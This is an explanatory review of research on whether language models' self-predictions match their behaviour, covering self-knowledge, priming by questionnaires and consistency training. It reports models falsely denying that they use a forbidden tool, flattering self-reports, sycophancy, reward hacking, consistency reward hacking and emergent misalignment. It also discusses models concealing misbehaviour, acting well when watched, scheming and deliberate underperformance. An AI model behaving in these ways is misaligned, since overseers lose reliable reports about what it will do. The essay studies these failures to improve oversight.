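The models may have a small amount of self-knowledge. After the researchers accounted for the other models' average behavior, predictions made with the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with what remained, mostly because of demographic bias and sycophancy. The correlation could also come from reading the questions in a way that the other models' average missed. More capable models did not clearly do better. Their predictions from a description alone scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

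Blandfort and Pawar think the models share a general picture of how AI assistants behave, learned from text about such assistants. When the smaller models predicted their own demographic bias, their predictions correlated 0.74 with each other and 0.35 with their own behavior. A shared picture would also explain why the predictions are so consistent.

### The same denial from models that behave differently

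PropensityBench tests whether an agent under mounting pressure will use a forbidden tool when a safe one is available. When Blandfort and Pawar described the situation and asked each model how often it would use the forbidden tool, every model gave the same denial in every condition. The denial was true in all ten test conditions for GPT-5.5, with or without reasoning, and for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning. The other nine entries used the forbidden tool about 42% of the time on average. An overseer who had only the models' answers could not have told the two groups apart.

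Rewording the question rarely helped. The researchers tried formal, plain, informal and slang versions on Llama 4 Maverick. When they combined slang with a remark that models do this all the time, the model stopped denying misbehavior, and its predictions correlated with its behavior at about 0.47. The same wording produced nothing useful from the other models. In general, pushing models to admit to more misbehavior made their predictions worse at distinguishing one condition from another.

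Asking about "you" also made the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they saw only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is creditable, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so they were not simply giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than their planned analyses. Asking about AI agents in general reduces the bias but does not remove it. On PropensityBench, those predictions were still 35 points too low.

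Making the question more explicit could change the answers a lot. For reward hacking, the researchers added an explanation of how the test worked, which described the behavior as picking a wrong answer for points, and changed nothing else. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%, even though the behavior they were predicting was the same. Before the change, predictions for reward hacking had been about right on average across all the models, so the explicit wording probably made them less accurate.

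A context consistency check would have caught this. But when a similar addition was made to the PropensityBench question, five of the six smaller models still answered exactly 0% in every condition. The check would therefore have flagged the reward hacking predictions, which were initially close to correct, and passed the PropensityBench denials, which were much further off.

Blandfort and Pawar can't say whether models that deny misbehavior are ignorant of it or misreporting it. They also can't rule out that some models recognized the evaluations and behaved better than usual. On evaluations with long tasks, the models saw only the opening situation even when they had the "exact questions", so poor predictions there may reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction. Three of the thirteen results the researchers had specified in advance did not hold up on the final test data, including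 an apparent self-knowledge advantage on PropensityBench and exam accuracy. The gains from training models to predict themselves were narrow.

### Preferences that match advice

The UK AI Security Institute found a much closer match between what models say and what they do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five unnamed frontier models' preferences among 72 entities that a user might donate money to. In one test, the models chose between two entities at a time, for all 2,556 possible pairs. In the other, they ranked 36 of the entities in a single list. The rankings from the two tests correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 for every model, so these preferences stayed stable when the format changed, unlike the self-descriptions in Contreras's study.

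The researchers then tested whether the preferences predicted behavior in separate conversations:

| Behavior | Relation to stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
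| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Two models did better for preferred entities, one did worse and two showed no clear difference |
| Web research and cybersecurity tasks to win money for an entity | No significant difference for any model |

The correlations for advice are so high partly because the two questions are so similar. The researchers measured preferences by asking which entity "has the most positive impact on the world", and behavior by asking which one a user who had just won the lottery should donate to. A model that judges an entity to do the most good will naturally recommend donating to it. The comparison is therefore close to a test of whether the model answers a reworded question consistently, although the second answer is also the behavior being studied.

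The refusals are better evidence because refusing does more than restate the same judgment. The link between stated preference and behavior mostly disappeared where the behavior least resembled the preference. On the reading questions, one model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least-preferred entities to 89.5% for its most-preferred ones, and every model's gap was under one percentage point. The longer tasks used only each model's five most-preferred and five least-preferred entities, and Slama and colleagues caution that they could have missed small effects.

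In this study, the researchers, not the models, predicted the models' behavior, using preferences that the models had no obvious reason to hide. Ranking one charity above another, for example, admits nothing, unlike saying "I would lie 40% of the time." The study also has no generic-agent question and does not test whether one model's preferences predict another's advice. They might do so quite well, since *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about a later experiment, reports that preferences were generally similar across the models it tested. That experiment offered models outcomes they preferred as incentives in a competition, and the paper on it, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), also describes a gap between preferences and behavior.

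Slama and colleagues list further limits. They tested only one type of entity, used mostly multiple-choice answers, and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. They found that preferences and behavior are correlated but did not show that one causes the other. They also did not test whether a model would deliberately underperform to pursue a hidden goal, a possibility that is one reason to care about its preferences.

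### Explanations that help an observer

Models can also describe themselves by explaining a decision they have made. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help someone else predict what the model will do next. For example, a model might decide that a patient does not have heart disease and give the patient's young age as the reason. An observer who believes the explanation would expect a different answer for an older patient, and the researchers can test that prediction by asking the model about one.

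They used 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. In most of the datasets, the two cases differed in no more than two features. Five other models acted as observers. Each saw the model's answer to the original case and predicted its answer to the similar one, both with and without the explanation. The researchers scored the explanations by how much of the remaining error they removed:

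$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a larger gain in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this as evidence of privileged access, though they also suggest that models may simply have learned some facts about themselves during training. The advantage is small. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. In each family, another model's explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

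That fits Blandfort and Pawar's results better than the two titles suggest. In both studies, most of the useful information in a model's self-description was not specific to that model. The positive result also comes from an easier task, in which the model explained a decision it had just made, the new case was very similar, and the observer already knew the original answer. Blandfort and Pawar's models had to estimate how often they would do something across many situations, and the behavior would often look bad. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, where the gain was 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes.

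Mayne and colleagues note that their score is an average, so a good score does not rule out very misleading explanations. Depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading 6% to 15% of the explanations. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question. The researchers tested only choices between two options, in settings where the models had no clear reason to hide their reasoning, and they have not yet applied the method to questions about alignment.

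## When being asked changes what the model does

A self-prediction can come true because the model made it. A model that has just written that it will keep its own judgment may stick to its answer when a user disagrees, partly because of that statement. It might defer to the user in a conversation where nobody asked for a prediction.

### Broad traits and specific intentions

The main experiment on this problem grew out of a puzzle about personality questionnaires. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on self-control and the "Big Five" personality traits, which include agreeableness and neuroticism, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology, such as a gambling game and a test of conformity. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected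 from studies of people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Yet the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant made these self-reports 40% to 45% less variable. Telling a model to play an agreeable person greatly raised the agreeableness it reported but had little effect on how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

Two features of this design could have hidden a real link. The questionnaires measured broad traits, which predict specific acts poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The models also answered the questionnaires in one conversation and did the tasks in another. Kocielnik and colleagues varied both features.

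One study compared the Big Five with questions from the theory of planned behavior, which holds that the best predictor of what people will do is their intention to do that specific thing in that specific situation. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47. For each task, models rated statements about two policies from 1 to 7. One statement was "I intend to follow independent judgement consistently when answering moral dilemmas", and the alternative policy was deferring to the user when uncertain.

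Eleven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, did four tasks. The risk-taking task was a 20-round card game where turning over more cards earned more points but made the models more likely to hit a bad card and lose the round's points. For sycophancy, the models judged 52 moral dilemmas, then saw each one again with the user suggesting the opposite answer. For honesty, they answered factual questions and stated their confidence, then stated it again after seeing their answer. For implicit bias, they sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" between two groups, such as Black and White.

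Each model rated each policy under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). The researchers correlated the ratings with how closely the model's behavior followed the policy. A positive correlation means the model more closely followed the policies it had rated higher. No prompt included an instruction to be consistent.

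When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the intention questions predicted behavior about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40 on the first three tasks. The best Big Five trait for each of those tasks had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Separating the conversations

The researchers then put the questions and the task in separate conversations with the same settings. The first two columns show how well self-reports predicted behavior. The last two show how well each model's self-reports and behavior each matched across the two arrangements.

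| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of self-reports | Stability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

On sycophancy, the link between words and behavior vanished. The models described themselves in much the same way in both arrangements, but how they behaved in one had no relation to how they behaved in the other. In Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, the behavior almost reversed. An overseer who only repeated the questionnaire would have seen fairly steady answers and no sign of this. (Self-reports were not stable on every task, since the figure for risk-taking is only 0.23.)

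Only two of the 11 models still had a clearly positive correlation across all the tasks when the conversations were separate. Claude Haiku 4.5's correlation fell from 0.75 in the shared conversation to 0.65 in separate ones, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3 235B's had been nearly as high as Haiku's in the shared conversation, at 0.72, but fell to −0.14.

Answering a questionnaire first changed how the models behaved. Without one, they gave in to the user on 55% of the dilemmas. They gave in on 0% after rating statements about independent judgment, and on 43% after rating statements about deferring. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions neither topic, cut the rate to 17%. It also raised the average number of cards the models turned over from 8.9 to 13.2.

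These figures don't show whether a model is influenced by its earlier answers or only by the questions. The independent-judgment questionnaire names the policy in 13 statements before the first dilemma, which might be enough to change the behavior whatever ratings the model gives. But models deferred less after the questionnaire about deferring than with no questionnaire, so they were not simply copying the policy it named. One way to find out would be to keep the questions in the context and replace the model's ratings with the opposite ones.

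A single question can also change the state it asks about. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built probes (simple readouts of a model's internal activity) for four states, including happiness and focus, and tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Asking a model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9 typically moved the readout 3.1 standard deviations from where the user's next real message would have left it. The ratings matched the readout taken after the question much better than the one taken before. But a question about the length of the model's last reply moved the readout just as far, so the effect isn't specific to questions about inner states. The researchers removed each question from the conversation afterward, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts or changes later behavior.

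### A common cause or a visible answer

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's self-report and its behavior might agree. In common-cause coupling, something stable in the model, such as a tendency acquired in training, produces both. In priming, the self-report influences the behavior because it is still in the context. Moving the self-report to a separate conversation removes the priming but leaves the common cause in place.

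They also compared how far a change of policy moved the models' ratings with how far it moved their behavior when both were in one conversation. They measured each shift in units of its own spread and divided the first by the second:

$$R = \frac{\text{average shift in ratings}}{\text{average shift in behavior}}$$

For sycophancy, the ratings moved by 0.92 units and the behavior by 7.50, so $R$ is 0.12. A low $R$ means that the behavior shifts easily toward whatever policy the questions mention. $R$ was 0.56 for risk-taking, 2.05 for honesty and 4.07 for implicit bias. The tasks with higher $R$ also kept stronger correlations, positive or negative, when the conversations were separate. That fits the account, though with four tasks the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24.

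Honesty provides the strongest evidence for a common cause that makes self-reports accurate, but the models varied widely around the average of 0.53. Three models scored 0.86 or higher in separate conversations, and seven scored 0.15 or lower. The researchers call the result provisional because the two honesty policies, reporting calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable, aren't opposites, so the usual check for models that agree with every statement doesn't work.

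A self-report can be inaccurate even when it shares a cause with the behavior, as research on implicit bias shows. The models rated unbiased sorting higher than quick, intuitive sorting, then sorted the words by stereotype in both arrangements. The researchers suggest that safety training taught the models to endorse fairness without removing the underlying associations. The self-reports were moderately stable and the behavior was almost perfectly stable, but the behavior contradicted the self-reports.

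A later study, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), looked for a common cause of self-reports and behavior inside four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It added the same pattern to a model's internal activity while the model answered a questionnaire and, separately, while it played a game of risk. If one internal disposition drove both, a pattern that changed it should have shifted both the answers and the behavior. Patterns made from descriptions of risk-loving or broadly outgoing people clearly shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but the behavior in none. Patterns made from the model's own choices in the game shifted its behavior in all 16 tests and had weak, inconsistent effects on its answers.

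The researchers could combine two patterns to make a model report more appetite for risk while taking less, or the reverse. This worked for 69% to 89% of the combinations they tried, depending on the model. The result counts against a shared cause for reported and actual risk-taking, which the earlier study had found to be only weakly linked, but it leaves open whether there is a shared cause for honesty.

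### Giving the model a persona

Separate conversations might have broken the link only because a temperature setting and a random seed didn't give the models much of an identity to carry over. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 30 short character descriptions, such as "A former Olympic discus thrower", and used the same description in both conversations.

The personas made the self-reports more stable. The correlation between a model's intention ratings in the two arrangements rose from 0.53 to 0.67, and the correlation for the Big Five trait of openness rose from 0.01 to 0.61.

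Behavior still did not match the self-reports. In separate conversations, the correlation between the two rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy, and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. None of the nine models that had lacked a clearly positive correlation gained one. In the two that had kept theirs, it fell from 0.65 to 0.40 for Haiku and from 0.66 to 0.50 for Llama 3.3. An overseer who scored these models on consistency would have preferred the versions with personas, although their self-reports predicted behavior no better, and sometimes worse.

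### Training a model on its own record

If models don't know how they behave, a developer could try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own answers to yes-or-no questions. Each training example showed several questions of one kind and asked the model to predict how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The correct reply was the rate the researchers had measured.

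The test used kinds of questions that the training had left out. Each model predicted its bias toward "yes", which is how much more often it endorsed a behavior when doing so meant answering "yes" rather than "no". The correlation between predicted and measured bias rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama 3.3 70B, from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma 4 31B, from 0.76 to 0.85 for Qwen2.5 72B and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

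The training also changed the behavior that the models were learning to predict. Llama's bias toward "yes" shifted by an average of 27 percentage points and Gemma's by 5. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the retrained Llama partly describes how it behaved before the training. Their correlations show this pattern more clearly for Qwen, whose new predictions correlated more strongly with its old behavior (0.95) than with its new behavior (0.85). Llama's new predictions correlated more strongly with its new behavior (0.93) than with its old behavior (0.74), though a correlation would miss any shift that was the same for every kind of question.

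The improvement was also narrow. On the researchers' test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.22. But the average behavior of other models also became a better predictor of Llama's behavior, by 0.13, and that prediction doesn't use Llama's self-reports. More than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge may therefore have come from Llama becoming a more typical model. Training Llama to predict single responses, as Binder and colleagues had done, raised its accuracy on that task from 46% to 74% but left its reports of broader tendencies almost unchanged.

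### Chasing a fixed point

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. A fixed point here is a rate that is still correct after someone has trained the model to announce it. An example with invented numbers shows how repeated training might reach one. Suppose a model gives in to users 40% of the time, and training it to announce a rate $a$ changes its behavior to

$$b = 0.1 + 0.4a$$

The developer trains it to announce 0.40, measures it again, trains it to announce the new rate, and so on:

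| Round | Rate the model learns to announce | Its behavior after that training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.204 |
| 3 | 0.204 | 0.182 |
| 4 | 0.182 | 0.173 |

In every round, the announcement exactly describes the model as it was before the training. The gap shrinks each time, and the numbers converge on the rate at which $a$ and $b$ are equal:

$$a = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.4} \approx 0.167$$

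After the first round, the model might output 0.40 for every wording of the question and still be wrong by 14 percentage points. By the end its prediction is accurate, but its behavior has changed a lot.

The error shrinks with each round because the multiplier, 0.4, is less than 1. If the multiplier were 0, the behavior would be 0.10 after the first round whatever rate the model had learned to announce, and the second announcement would be correct. If it were above 1, the error would grow with each round unless the model started exactly at the fixed point. If $b = a$, any announcement would come true, whether 5% or 95%, so we could not infer from perfect accuracy how the model had behaved before. Nobody knows the real relation, or whether it is linear. Blandfort and Pawar report results for one round of training.

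The same arithmetic could apply within a conversation, where the announcement affects the model through its context instead of through training. The sycophancy result suggests that the multiplier can be large in that case.

### When a model keeps its word

Training can close the gap between what a model says and what it does by changing either one. Pres and colleagues call training that fits the description to the behavior self-description, and training that fits the behavior to the description self-alignment. They point out that models often claim to behave well, and they propose training models to live up to those claims. Suppose a model denies that it would ever use a forbidden tool but sometimes uses it. Self-description would teach it to admit how often it does, and self-alignment would teach it to stop. Both would make its self-predictions more accurate, but most overseers would rather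 have the model that stops using the tool.

The case for trusting a model that adjusts its behavior to match its word is that an overseer ultimately cares about what the model will do. A kept commitment is useful even if it was a poor description of the model beforehand. Similarly, when a friend who is usually late promises to be on time, the promise matters because it may change what the friend does. In the sycophancy task, the models gave in on more than half of the dilemmas, but on none after a short questionnaire about independent judgment. An operator could put such questions at the start of every conversation at almost no cost.

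The main objection is that the commitment may hold only while the statement remains in the model's context. Kocielnik and colleagues tested behavior soon after the questionnaire, not in long tasks with software tools. In such tasks, the software around a model may shorten or drop earlier text, and the model may hand part of the work to another agent that never received the statement. If the behavior depends on the statement, it could then change while the model's self-reports stay the same.

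The models were also too easily influenced for their statements to count as firm commitments, even when they acted on them. After rating statements about a gain-seeking strategy, they turned over an average of 18.9 cards, compared with 8.1 after rating statements about avoiding losses. If the person asking can choose the model's strategy, a later user could undo an operator's work by asking about a different one.

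Mistaking a commitment for a prediction is also dangerous in a safety test. An evaluator who asked these models about independent judgment and then tested them in the same conversation would have found no sycophancy, even though the same models gave in to users 55% of the time when they weren't asked first. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that this could produce misleading safety certifications.

An evaluator can tell which kind of statement a model has made by running the task with no statement in the context, with the model's own statement, and with the opposite statement. If the model behaves as it predicted in all three runs, the prediction describes a stable tendency. If it does so only when its own statement is present, the statement works as a commitment, and someone has to keep it in the context. If the model follows whichever statement is present, the statement works as an instruction,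 and the operator might as well write the instruction directly.

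## How consistency can rise without accuracy

Self-predictions can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, whether or not anyone intends it. A model can give the same answer to every question, and training that rewards agreement can push it toward doing so. Ordinary training can also give a model a standard self-description. A model that is concealing something could also keep repeating a simple false account.

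### Answers that always agree

A model that always answers "I would never do that" passes any agreement test. As in the Bayesian example, an overseer learns less from a pass when more of the inaccurate models answer this way. Adding questions with opposite meanings helps only a little. It catches a model that says yes to both "Will you refuse?" and "Will you answer?", but not a model that always predicts refusal, because that model says yes to the first and no to the second.

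Consistency training can produce constant answers because they satisfy its objective perfectly. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general form of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[d\big(f(x, \tau_1),\, f(x, \tau_2)\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two versions of the same input $x$, such as two wordings, and $d$ is the distance between the outputs. The distance is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs are identical. A model that predicts an 80% chance of success on every task therefore has the lowest possible loss, as does one that always predicts 10%. Researchers call these constant answers trivial solutions. A model that perfectly predicts its success rate on each task under every wording has the same loss. Because the loss doesn't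 depend on how the model actually performs, training on it doesn't favor the accurate model.

### Agreement that outruns accuracy

Some researchers train models on problems without an answer key by using majority votes. The model answers each question many times, and the training rewards every attempt that matches the most common answer. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and tracked the majority ratio:

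$$r_{\text{maj}} = \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{N}$$

The ratio is the share of the $N$ attempts that give the most common answer. It rose much faster than when Yang and colleagues trained the same model with the correct answers, but accuracy did not keep up. Soon after the ratio reached its ceiling, at around step 125, accuracy leveled off too. They call this consistency reward hacking because the model is rewarded for giving the same answer repeatedly, whether or not it is correct.

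The training still raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%. Training with the correct answers reached 62.7%, but that figure is inflated because the researchers tested the model on the problems it had trained on.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) offers an explanation. If the model makes enough attempts at each question, the whole reward goes to the answer that was most common at the start, so training makes that answer even more common. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 40 of them, the correct answer leads with 60% of the attempts. On the other 60, a wrong answer leads with 50% and the correct one gets 20%. The model's accuracy is 36%, and its average majority ratio is 54%. If training continues until the model always gives the leading answer to each question, the majority ratio reaches 100%, but accuracy rises only to 40%.

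A reward can change which answer is most common only if it depends on what the answer says, as when code is run to check the answer. The equivalent check for a self-prediction is to compare it with what the model does.

The model can also learn to give the same answer regardless of the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on science problems with majority-vote rewards. By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer both to a question about dissolving sugar in water and to one about the top speed of a wheel, even though its written reasoning had reached the correct answers, 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$. It earned the full reward on both questions because all its attempts ended in 0.

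Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by giving less weight to questions on which the attempts produced very few different answers. The majority ratio then rose more slowly and settled at a lower level, meaning the attempts agreed less. The reweighting alone raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points across five models.

### A standard self-description

A model can acquire a fixed self-description even if its developer never trains it for consistency. Developers usually score each reply on its own. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-CTRL* that a model can therefore learn to give plausible answers about itself that do not predict what it does. When asked how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replied that it would not respond to requests invoking stereotypes. A rater who saw only that reply would have found nothing wrong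 with it, but the model then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

Such a description would probably stay the same if the question were reworded. That would fit Han and colleagues' finding that assistant training made models' self-reports more stable, though the reports barely predicted behavior. Personas had a similar effect.

A developer can train a model both to refuse certain requests and to predict that it will refuse them. The self-prediction will be accurate to the extent that the refusal training worked, but it could be just as consistent if that training had failed.

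### Lies that are easy to keep straight

A model whose goals conflict with its overseers' might have a reason to misreport its behavior. Pres and colleagues consider this possibility in *Position*, their argument for consistency training. Strong pressure to be consistent everywhere might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, including how people train and test it. It could then use that picture to behave well when observed and pursue other aims elsewhere, while describing itself the same way throughout.

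They reply that deception becomes harder to sustain as the checks cover a wider range of situations. This argument works well for detailed stories. A false account with ten details has 45 pairs that could conflict. A model that starts each conversation with no memory of the last would also have to invent the same ten details every time.

The argument is much weaker for flat denials. "I would never do that" has no details to keep consistent, and the model doesn't need to remember having said it. Models can keep up such a denial even without any known motive, as they did about the forbidden tool in PropensityBench. If an overseer asks what the model would do instead, it can truthfully describe the safe option without revealing how often it takes the other one. A false denial may conflict only with the model's behavior, so more questions may never expose it.

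Pres and colleagues also suggest that a model trained to explain itself faithfully might report its deceptive intent. That could happen, but an overseer would first need evidence that the training had worked on behavior the model had a reason to hide.

### Consistency training on deliberately flawed models

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested what consistency training does to models that already behave badly. They fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to create 108 "model organisms", each with one of four failures:

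- **Reward hacking:** the model cheats on tasks, for instance by writing code that works only on the test cases or by choosing a lenient grader.
- **Emergent misalignment:** after training on risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.
- **Spurious correlation:** the model judges restaurant reviews by whether they mention ambiance.
- **Sycophancy:** after about 20 examples of confirming users' correct arithmetic, the model also confirms wrong answers.

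They then applied seven kinds of consistency training:

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The model writes three responses, and training uses the one it found most probable |
| Diverse decoding | The model generates responses in three different ways, and a separate model picks one |
| Multi-view consistency | Training keeps a plain answer only if it agrees with a step-by-step answer or one in a data format |
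| Self-refinement | The model drafts a response and then improves it |
| Self-rewarding | The model scores its own response from 0 to 5, and training uses the response with its score |
| Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) | The model learns to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | The same, but matching the model's internal activity instead of its words |

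The first five methods create new training examples. For example, to apply self-confidence to a reward-hacking model, the researchers gave it 500 new prompts, fine-tuned it on its most probable response to each, and measured its cheating again.

The outcome depended heavily on the failure. The second column below covers all the methods, and the others give average changes in percentage points for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters:

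| Failure | Runs in which it became less common | First five methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training tended to suppress reward hacking and emergent misalignment but amplify sycophancy. Results varied a lot between runs. For example, diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average but made it worse in some runs.

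The large improvements from ACT and BCT may partly reflect damage to the models. Africa and Mani report that models trained with these methods scored 28% and 26% on MMLU, a four-option exam where guessing scores about 25%, compared with about 52% for the other methods. Their breakdown of the scores by base model doesn't match the 52% figure, so the size of the loss is unclear.

The sycophancy result may also not apply to the assistants people use. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first five methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average, but in the version already trained as an assistant, the average change was −0.2 points. Earlier researchers found that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani explain that those models usually answered well when the prompt contained no cue, so training taught them to give the same good answers when it did. Their own models were often sycophantic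 even without the cue, and training taught them to repeat those sycophantic answers when the cue was present.

### Does choosing by score explain the changes?

Several of these methods generate candidate responses and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove when this makes a failure more common. Let $M$ be 1 if a response is misaligned and 0 if not, let $S$ be its score, and define

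$$\eta(s) = P(M = 1 \mid S = s)$$

as the chance that a response with score $s$ is misaligned. If the model draws $k$ independent responses, the highest score $S_{(k)}$ tends to be higher than the score of a single response, because all $k$ must fall below a value $t$ for the highest to do so:

$$P(S_{(k)} \le t) = P(S \le t)^k \le P(S \le t)$$

The chance that the chosen response is misaligned is $\mathbb{E}[\eta(S_{(k)})]$. Choosing the top-scoring response makes misalignment more common if $\eta$ rises with the score and less common if $\eta$ falls, and adding candidates strengthens either effect. If $\eta$ is flat, choosing by score doesn't change the misalignment rate.

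Suppose half of a model's responses score high and half score low, and 60% of the high-scoring ones and 40% of the low-scoring ones are misaligned. A single response drawn at random is misaligned 50% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of three such responses raises this to 57.5%, because at least one of the three scores high seven times in eight.

In most of the combinations Africa and Mani examined, $\eta$ varied by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring responses. Choosing by score should therefore have had little effect, yet the models' behavior often changed a great deal. Adding candidates didn't reliably strengthen the effect. In a test on one reward-hacking model, self-rewarding reduced the failure by 22.0 points with a single candidate and by 7.3 points with sixteen.

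They conclude that a shift in the training data explains more than selection does. Fine-tuning a model on a new set of responses can change its behavior even if nobody has chosen the better or worse ones. They define the size of the shift as

$$\Delta_{\text{dist}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $P$ is the model's original distribution of responses to a prompt $x$, $Q$ is the distribution of the new training responses, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$.

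Africa and Mani also trained models on their single most likely response to each prompt, without scoring, to separate this shift from the effect of selection. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, much as the consistency methods did. It left average sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points), while four of the first five methods raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. Selecting or refining responses may therefore contribute to sycophancy. The evidence is weak because only one of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, and most of the consistency methods also used more random sampling. They acknowledge that they do not have a complete causal account.

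Africa and Mani suspect that consistency training suppresses brittle behavior and entrenches coherent behavior. Sycophantic responses followed a template of validation and praise, while reward hacking varied widely. Training responses from an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this measures differences between two models, whereas brittleness is how much one model's behavior changes when its prompt changes. In a smaller test on 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking became more common in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking may be more coherent in larger models.

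### What carries over to self-predictions

This study measured how models behave but did not ask them to predict anything, so its results can't show that consistency training makes self-predictions less accurate.

The proof carries over to self-predictions because it holds for any yes-or-no property. Here $M$ is 1 when a self-prediction is wrong. If the model's more confident self-predictions are wrong more often, training on the most confident of several will favor errors. Nobody has measured $\eta$ for self-predictions in this way.

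The idea that training entrenches whatever is already stable is only a conjecture when applied here. If it is right, consistency training would preserve flat denials, which are among the most stable answers, and might spread them to questions that the model had been answering in more varied and informative ways. Africa and Mani did not test models that scheme, or pursue hidden goals, but they expect scheming to be a coherent failure too.

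Consistency training can also make an accurate self-prediction out of date. The reward-hacking models cheated about 76% of the time before consistency training. If a model predicted this rate correctly and kept predicting it after ACT had changed its behavior by the average amount, its prediction would be off by 55 points.

### The case for training on consistency

Pres and colleagues cite the sycophancy result and still argue for consistency training. Many failures are invisible one answer at a time. A reply that agrees with a user may look reasonable until someone compares it with the reply to a user who holds the opposite view. Ordinary training never makes that comparison. To avoid trivial solutions, they propose optimizing consistency together with an objective based on ground truth, for example by maximizing

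$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ now rewards correct or helpful answers, $\phi$ rewards consistency, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

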